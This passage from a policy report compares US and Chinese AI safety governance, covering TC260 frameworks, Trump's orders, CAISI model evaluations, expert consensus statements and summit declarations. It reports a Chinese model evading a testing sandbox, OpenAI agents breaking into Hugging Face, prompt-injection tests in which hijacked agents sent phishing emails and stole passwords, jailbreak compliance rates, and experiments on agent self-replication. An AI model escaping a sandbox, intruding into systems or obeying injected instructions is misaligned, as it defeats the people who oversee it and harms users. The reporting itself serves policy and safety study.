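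The opposite reading is that specialists wrote their own concerns into the framework, and that the Party allows this because it gives up nothing by doing so. Chinese officials routinely repeat leaders' phrases in their writing, and this does not prove that anybody will act on them. The same section of 3.0 that mentions catastrophic risk also makes innovation and development the "第一要务" (first priority). When TC260 turned its 2024 chatbot rules into the standard that companies now have to pass, it left out the sentence on weapons and self-replication, which it could easily have kept if the leadership had insisted on addressing catastrophic risk.

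Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards. These tests are more basic than tests for deception or help with a pathogen, so a state that still lacks them is some way from enforcing the most serious parts of the framework.

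What Chinese laboratories do is a better guide to what China means by AI safety than what officials write, and practice differs sharply between public research and private companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests for several forms of loss of control. The researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. They also examined how agents change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools, and observed the agent OpenClaw on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They tested agents for self-replication when resources were scarce, and proposed and tried out countermeasures.

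This is serious work on the dangers that Western safety researchers discuss, and the laboratory is a member of the association. The work also covers some of the same subjects as 3.0, which discusses social platforms for agents, according to OhmyNews. The overlap suggests that the drafters follow such research, though they could as easily have read about Moltbook in the news.

The companies that build China's leading models publish much less. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published policies on when a model's capabilities would be dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. The list includes firms from South Korea, Canada and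 the United Arab Emirates but none from China. Outside testing has also raised concerns about a Chinese model. In 2026 researchers reported that Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, had got around a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

If TC260's first two editions had put much pressure on companies over catastrophic risk, at least one large developer would probably have advertised its compliance, if only to win the customer trust that Wen mentions. Unpublished tests may still exist, since a Chinese company has more reason to satisfy the CAC than to impress foreign readers. Both surveys also predate 3.0, and companies may not follow the policies they publish.

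The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the first reading. Chinese leaders appear to worry about AI that acts outside human control, and they have begun to act where that worry overlaps with problems they already have, such as agents in daily use and attacks on infrastructure. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, were a threat to China's critical infrastructure. His warning reflects fear of a rival as well as fear of catastrophe. There is much less sign of binding action on biological and chemical weapons, even though the 2025 framework was explicit about them.

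The mandatory standard on agents will be the first test of whether the most alarming passages of 3.0 become law. That will happen if the standard requires companies to check whether an agent deceives its evaluators or resists shutdown, and lets regulators hold back one that does. If it covers only passwords, permissions and records, those passages will remain advice. Chinese regulators can delay products when they choose to. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, though those rules were mainly about content.

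## The American turn from AI safety to AI security

China's content rules bind companies, but its guidance on catastrophic risk is not binding. In the United States, almost all federal policy on AI safety has been voluntary, and the White House has changed its view of what "AI safety" covers since 2023.

### From the 2023 order to the Action Plan

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The order, preserved in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, covered all three families of harm. Companies training the most powerful models had to report on the training to the government and share their safety test results. The order defined the models of concern as those that might help people without expertise make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help attackers break into computer systems, or evade human control by deceiving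 people. On content and social harm, Biden asked for ways to label AI-generated material and told agencies to guard against discrimination by automated systems, but he did not forbid any political opinion.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to do the technical work. The institute had no power to compel anyone, but leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2024 it tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its British counterpart. The tests measured the models' skill in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Skill in software development is relevant to loss of control because a model that writes good software might help build its successor.

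Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order mentions neither misuse for mass harm nor loss of control. The only concern it raises about AI systems themselves is ideological bias in their content. In February the administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and in June the Commerce Department replaced the Safety Institute with CAISI.

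The replacement order had also called for an action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), three further orders came with it, on data centres, exports of American AI and the neutrality of models that the government buys. The plan, reprinted in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), took up misuse again as a national security issue. It directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it called for screening customers who order synthetic DNA. It treated loss of control mainly as a research subject, recommending work on understanding and controlling models, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems that behave unpredictably.

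American policy still addressed the content AI models produce, but its targets changed after Biden left office. The plan told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

### The order on "woke AI"

The neutrality order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles.

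- *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.
- *Ideological neutrality* means that a model is nonpartisan and does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

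Trump gave examples of the AI behavior he objected to. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other races. A third model's output stated that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" but does not mention existential threats from AI.

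The rule applies only to companies that sell to the federal government. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". He gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, 120 days to write guidance for agencies. The guidance had to account for technical limits, let vendors take different approaches and make exceptions for national security systems. It also had to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgments, such as by sharing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. New contracts must include the two principles. If a vendor violates them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

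Critics thought the order was partisan, as its title suggests. Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice, since it surely could not require algorithms to favour discrimination. The order gives little guidance. It names no conservative or nationalist dogma, and an agency head who wanted to end a contract could interpret "partisan" broadly.

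The obvious comparison is with China's rules for chatbots.

| | American neutrality order | Chinese content rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Language models that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| Enforcement | Contract terms; the vendor can lose the contract and pay for removal | Testing and filing before launch; orders to correct; suspension |
| What is forbidden | Untruthful answers to factual questions; deliberate partisan slant that the user cannot see | 31 risks, among them subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, discrimination and false information |
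| How officials check | No fixed test in the order; disclosure can be enough for neutrality | At least 2,000 questions, with set pass rates |

Like China's government, the American government has decided that certain political ideas distort AI systems' answers, and it uses its power over companies to keep those ideas out. Both governments also rely on loosely defined terms. The American rule may affect more than federal offices, because a company is unlikely to train separate models for the government and for everyone else. Trump evidently wanted this wider effect, since he urged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology when he signed the order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

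The American order differs from China's rules in what it covers and in what a company may still do. An American firm can sell the public a chatbot that argues for racial quotas, while a Chinese firm would break the law by offering the public one that argues for Taiwan's independence. The American order does not protect the government from criticism, whereas the first group of risks on China's list is meant to protect the state. An American vendor can also keep a slant in its model by disclosing it, but disclosure would not help a Chinese company whose model promotes separatism.

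The two sets of rules treat discrimination differently. China's chatbot test requires more questions about discrimination than about any other group of risks. Trump's order also condemns discrimination by race or sex, but it counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological. A developer could probably satisfy both governments, but a joint agency with authority over "bias" would have a harder time because its two largest members would disagree about which models were biased.

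### How CAISI tests Chinese models

American officials do evaluate the political content of Chinese chatbots' answers. According to a government memo described in Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025), the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models standard questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's line. CAISI published the first large evaluation on 30 September 2025.

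CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap was wider on security. Testers gave AI agents ordinary office tasks and planted malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

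The political test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American ones. The gap was much larger in Chinese than in English. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives at a rate of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, while the American models stayed at 2 to 3 percent.

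CAISI ran the same kind of test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results in December. Each question in the test has Communist Party talking points attached, and the "CCP alignment score" is the average share of them that a model goes along with. Kimi K2 scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with September's because the question set had grown since then.

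The finding is probably sound. CAISI rated DeepSeek's R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), using data from the non-profit SpeechMap, had already called it the most tightly controlled version that DeepSeek had released. But CAISI's staff decided which claims counted as Party narratives, and they published no similar score for American official narratives in American models. A Chinese institute could build such a benchmark in a few weeks, and it would no doubt find that GPT-5 reflected American official views.

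The evidence is also mixed on how far these narratives carry over to models built on Chinese ones. *Guided Intelligence*, from the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance of opinion. By contrast, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model trained from it answered that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

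The three evaluations CAISI released between May and July 2026 focused on what Chinese models could do and which dangerous requests they would help with. None of the evaluations it published in 2026 included a political test.

- DeepSeek V4 Pro, evaluated in April, was about eight months behind the leading American models on nine benchmarks, according to CAISI (2026). It also cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that did the American side no favours.
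- GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that it answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and the strongest American models to step 28.5. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, found that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

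The change may reflect new priorities, or only the limits of a small staff. Either way, an American delegation that brought these three reports to a joint agency would be discussing misuse, which Chinese specialists have written about at length. The September 2025 report would start a quarrel, especially since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced it as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous". Each government now treats the other's messages in chatbots as a security threat. CAISI's tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" in foreign AI, and TC260's framework warns of cognitive warfare.

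### Safety returns in 2026 under other names

In 2026 the administration restored some of what it had abolished. On 5 May it announced voluntary agreements under which several leading developers would let CAISI examine new models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this a full circle, which overstates it, because Biden required reports from developers and Trump only invites them. Trump's order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial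 Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also presents the danger as a matter of national security and opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

CAISI has more formal tasks than before, but its position is weak. It is the industry's main government contact for testing, compares American and foreign models, tracks the spread of foreign AI and works on standards for agents. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes an office with no permanent head and $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former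 officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the office money.

Slow publication is an older problem. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish the center in law. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can rename or close the body that would represent American expertise in a joint agency.

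On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

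Under the accord, companies are to watch for misuse that could cause mass harm in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep their models from breaking into computer systems that nobody meant them to enter, a form of loss of control that had occurred that summer when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. TC260 had described much the same event in its framework two weeks earlier. On paper, the two governments' positions were closer that month than at any time since Trump returned to office. The accord does not cover disinformation, bias or political content.

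The accord is a weak safeguard. It creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company could choose its own auditor and tests. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The accord does say that it "may make sense" to write the steps into law later. TC260's framework is also voluntary, but the committee can turn its own advice into standards, whereas the White House would need Congress or a regulator to act.

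An order issued the same day directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. In late November, Trump said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory but did not say for whom, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, which nobody has built. A treaty that gave an agency authority over "super intelligence" might therefore cover only those systems, or all AI, including customer-service chatbots.

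### What the president says, and what others in America mean by safety

By 11 September, Trump himself had brushed aside warnings of human extinction and said his priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). A few days later he told a technology conference by telephone that "the whole thing is a hoax" and that robots would not take over. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also attacked Anthropic's Dario Amodei for wanting to slow development. In Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good".

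Trump has usually added a qualification. In the "hoax" call he also said that "we have to be careful", and officials acted on that. In November his AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and how to persuade banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The administration has not announced any mandatory reporting. The White House appears to reject extinction as a reason for policy but accept hacking, weapons and runaway agents. A Chinese negotiator could work with that position as long as nobody asked the president to endorse a preamble about human survival.

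State governments keep a broader idea of safety. California has laws on companion chatbots, the subject of China's newest rules, and on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, including a model's escape from its developer's control. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were pressing ahead with their own rules although Trump had signed an order in December 2025 to curb state AI laws. In New York, large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and, from then on, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state has also started its own testing programme at Binghamton University, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, although the researchers can study only what companies make public.

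The laboratories also worry about a wider range of risks than the White House does. Most of the American companies that signed the accord had already published policies on dangerous capabilities, which METR has compared. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratory employees, members of Congress and the European Union were all calling for limits in the same week that Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. OpenAI asked for more money and support for CAISI.

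Neither the states nor the companies can sign a treaty, but they could make one easier or harder to carry out. New York and California already collect some of the information that a joint agency would need to inspect an American laboratory, under laws that the White House has tried to curb. Federal policy may also change again after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A mandate that Beijing negotiated with Trump's officials before then might rest on a narrower idea of safety than the one Congress later writes into law.

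## Common ground in policy documents and expert statements

The study of 44 documents by Siddiqui and colleagues is still the most detailed comparison of American and Chinese positions on AI risk. They read the texts in their original languages to find subjects that officials from the two countries could usefully discuss.

### Comparing 44 documents

Thirty of the documents are Chinese and 14 are American. The researchers took the government texts from the Digital Policy Alert database and a report by Concordia AI. They added company papers, including white papers from Alibaba and Tencent and technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They left out local rules, such as California's. They also left out international declarations, because they wanted to see what each side tells its own public.

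The team worked line by line, marking every passage about a risk or a way of governing it, using categories adapted from the AGORA archive. This produced 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors then judged each category separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it showed some agreement alongside key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

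| Risk | Overlap | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Limited transparency to users | Strong | Both sides want users to have information about a system and its output |
| Poor reliability | Strong | Both want systems to perform as required |
| Lack of robustness | Moderate | Both use the idea, but perhaps not the same definition |
| Bias and discrimination | Moderate | Similar protected groups; American texts say more about decisions made with AI |
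| Lack of interpretability | Moderate | Chinese texts treat opaque models as an inherent problem; American texts are more hopeful about remedies |
| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Close agreement on weapons, much less on persuasion and self-replication |
| Weak cybersecurity | Moderate | Both fear theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters); Chinese texts say more about general software flaws |
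| Lack of privacy | Weak | Rated but not discussed |

The two strong ratings concern ordinary product quality, which would give a catastrophic-risk agency little to do. The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities covers widely varying levels of overlap, because the category combines weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the researchers saw "quite strong overlap". They found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more in the American ones.

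Even on weapons, the two sides were testing for different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank tied to the industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its safety benchmark, listing them under content security alongside gambling and pornography. Biden administration officials wanted to know how much more a model would help a weapon-maker than the internet already does.

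There was less agreement on how to govern AI. Both sides favoured using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, academics and officials together to discuss it. The researchers rated overlap as moderate on testing, outside audits and licensing. American documents treated independent auditors as desirable, whereas Chinese ones mostly offered them as an option for companies that could not test their own models. The researchers rated overlap as weak on risk assessment, information disclosure and controls on inputs such as computing power, all of which an agency that inspected laboratories would need.

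The study has other limits that matter for a mandate. Its eight risk categories leave out political content, the main subject of China's binding rules, so the ratings omit the sharpest disagreement. Its discussion covers only the areas of strong and moderate overlap, which helps a diplomat choose an opening topic but gives little warning of where talks would fail. Company documents supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages, so "China" in the results often means Alibaba or Tencent. On the American side, 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch, and Biden's order was the richest source.

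A repeat of the exercise today would probably give different ratings, because Biden's order has been revoked and TC260's sentence on weapons and self-replication is gone. Overlap on bias would fall because of Trump's order on "woke AI", while overlap on loss of control would probably rise because of the White House accord and the latest edition of TC260's framework.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from non-state actors, while standards bodies work on reliability and robustness. This division would suit a narrow agency, which could leave product safety to organisations that already handle it.

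### What experts in each country have said

Individual experts' statements are blunter than official documents. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements on the most advanced AI and its extreme risks. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and used the results to find related terms such as "existential risk". They gave priority to senior academics, company experts, officials and people who advise officials.

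Similar fears appear in Chinese and American statements about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would end in catastrophe by default. The head of a national cybersecurity laboratory at Guangzhou University warned of machines that harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In Washington, Dario Amodei told senators that highly autonomous systems could be misused or make catastrophic mistakes. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

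These quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They say that their method was subjective, and they describe the Chinese scholars who fear for human existence as an influential minority. The speakers also differ in position, since the Americans include several elected legislators and the Chinese are nearly all professors. The only official Chinese text Wasil and Durgin cite on AI that deceives people or copies itself is the passage that TC260 has since dropped.

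Both countries also expressed support for international cooperation, but with different partners in mind. China's 2023 initiative supported an institution within the United Nations framework and equal access to the technology for all countries. An American bill directed officials to form coalitions with "like-minded countries", which probably excludes China.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

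Experts have also agreed on common wording. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its red lines are limits that no AI system may cross, whatever the benefit. For example, a system may not copy itself without human approval or deceive regulators.

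IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice later that year, proposed that developers prove to their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. An international body could in time set standards for verification, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. Chinese inspectors would examine Chinese laboratories and American inspectors American ones, which would require a much smaller concession from each government than admitting foreign inspectors.

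Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the latest statement, from a meeting in London on 17–19 April 2026, in English and Chinese. The statement is mainly about misuse. The signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and wanted governments to urgently protect hospitals, power grids and water systems. They expected the threat of biological attacks to develop more slowly. The statement mentions loss of control, the subject of the Beijing red lines, only near the end, among future risks.

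The signatories made several specific requests:

- thresholds for cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, written into "a legal compact";
- oversight of biological capability in tiers, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens;
- compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material;
- filtering of the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models.

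They gave the United States and China "a particular responsibility for coordination". The main recommendation avoids the translation problem by naming cyberattacks (网络攻击) and biological misuse (生物滥用) in both languages, without using the word *anquan*.

The founders hold university posts, and no government joined the scientists and governance specialists who signed. The closest official policies, Trump's June 2026 order and TC260's framework, are voluntary for developers, whereas the London group wanted a legal obligation.

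Biologists and security specialists from both countries have agreed on a narrower issue, biological risk. In 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), which warns that AI could help people design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature, perhaps within a few years. Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University signed it alongside American specialists, all in a personal capacity. In February 2026, after unofficial (Track II) talks, the American and Chinese participants issued NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which calls for countries to cooperate to keep non-state actors from misusing biology.

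Both groups wrote about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, so neither had to accuse a state. Their agreement therefore does not cover a government that uses AI for its own weapons programme.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government convened scientists in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The second meeting led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The organisers circulated a draft and revised it until it reflected broad agreement.

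The contributors name harms in seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and sexual imagery, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. They think a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. They consider the science on child abuse imagery fairly mature and see getting companies to adopt common safeguards as the main obstacle. Political speech and disinformation do not have their own area.

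Some of the research they want would matter directly to a joint agency, including tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping a promise without revealing trade secrets. They argue that rivals can share much of this work with little loss of competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety.

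The contributors all took part as individuals. They include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and two researchers from CAICT, but nobody from CAISI, the CAC or TC260. The closest match with official policy is on agents. A companion report sets out ten principles, among them giving an agent as few permissions as possible, a traceable identity and human oversight. TC260 recommended much the same two months later in the appendix to its framework. Official policy may have influenced the companion report instead, since the report drew on existing Chinese and American guidance.

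### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is the broadest and least specific of these texts. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories ask governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. They mention engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, but also disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations.

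More than 300 prominent people signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan signed from Tsinghua, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, from the American side. The campaign's featured signatories include sitting legislators from California, Italy and the European Parliament, but no serving official of the American federal government or the Chinese government. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also signed, and Beijing would be unlikely to put its name beside hers on an official text.

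Signatories committed to little, because the campaign endorses no particular red line. It gives examples, including self-replicating AI, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but leaves the choice to diplomats and scientists. Z.ai also signed, although the Future of Life Institute found two months later that the company had published no safety framework.

The campaigners report that the same six subjects came up at all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They also claim that China's premier, Li Qiang, and JD Vance both support binding international guardrails, but they quote neither. Washington and Beijing have plainly accepted only one of the campaigners' examples, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which they agreed on in 2024, before the campaign began.

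### From specialists to governments

The best reason to expect governments to follow scientists is the precedent of the Pugwash conferences. At the first, in 1957, about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Canada. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the later conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Scientists who have already worked out definitions and inspection methods can save diplomats years once their leaders decide to negotiate.

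Chinese signatures on these texts may also carry more official weight than they appear to. Yao and Xue are leading figures in the association that represents China to foreign safety institutes, and scholars in such positions would probably not keep signing if the authorities objected. Three American policy specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, visited China shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026 to make the case about the risk of losing control of AI. They report in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they found a basis for structured dialogue.

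The IDAIS, biosecurity, Singapore and red lines texts are closer to one piece of evidence for common ground than to four, because the groups behind them overlap. Yao's name is on all four, and Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin appear on three. The groups also reached agreement partly by leaving out what governments disagree about. The Singapore contributors excluded policy, the London signatories wrote about non-state actors, and the red lines campaign did not specify the red lines.

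Governments also have priorities other than safety. The organisers of one international AI meeting in summer 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. That result covers governments in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Washington and Beijing, but the American representative at the meeting emphasised adoption and economic growth.

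People who agree about a danger may still disagree about who should deal with it. The London scientists looked to the United States and China in particular. ETV Bharat reports that when China's foreign ministry spokesperson called in September 2026 for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", he wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came eleven years after the first Pugwash conference, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect after forty. IDAIS is three years old, and its record so far gives little reason to expect binding rules soon. The record does suggest that specialists can identify harms that officials will be able to discuss without a quarrel. That inference is weaker for the United States, where the president has called fears of extinction a hoax, than for China, where Xi has spoken of forestalling loss of control.

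### The harms with the strongest documented agreement

The list runs from the strongest agreement to the weakest, counting official documents more heavily than experts' statements.

- **Biological and chemical weapons in the hands of non-state actors.** The joint statements cover this danger, the 44-document study found close overlap on it, and both TC260's framework and the White House accord include it. China still has no binding test for it.
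- **AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists, above all on infrastructure.** Specialists regard this as the most urgent danger, and both governments list it. The agreement stops at attacks by states, which each government suspects the other of preparing.
- **AI systems that act outside human control.** Scientists from both countries have agreed on this since 2023. The two governments came close to each other only in 2026, through advice and voluntary pledges.
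- **Unreliable products and uninformed users.** The 44-document study rated overlap here as strong, but on documents from 2024 and earlier. Standards bodies could deal with most of it.
- **Sexual abuse imagery of children.** The Singapore contributors and the red lines workshops both named the abuse of children, and neither government defends such material. It would fall outside a mandate limited to catastrophic risk.

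## Summit declarations the two governments signed or refused

Since 2023, governments have issued declarations at four international AI summits and adopted texts on AI in the United Nations General Assembly. Unlike scientists, who commit only themselves when they sign a statement on AI, ministers commit their governments, at least to the wording. The summit declarations are not legally binding, but they are good evidence of what each government will accept, because any government that disliked the wording could decline to sign.

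| Text | United States | China | Reason for staying out | Harms or aims named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | – | Misuse, loss of control, disinformation; possible "catastrophic" harm |
| General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | – | Need for safeguards; sustainable development |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Signed | Not at the leaders' session | No invitation | "Broad range of risks", none specified |
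| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | None known | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades oversight or copies itself |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Did not sign the Paris text reaffirming its plans for AI | Signed the Paris text | See Paris | A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Reported dislike of wording on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment | Digital divides, jobs, energy use, information integrity |
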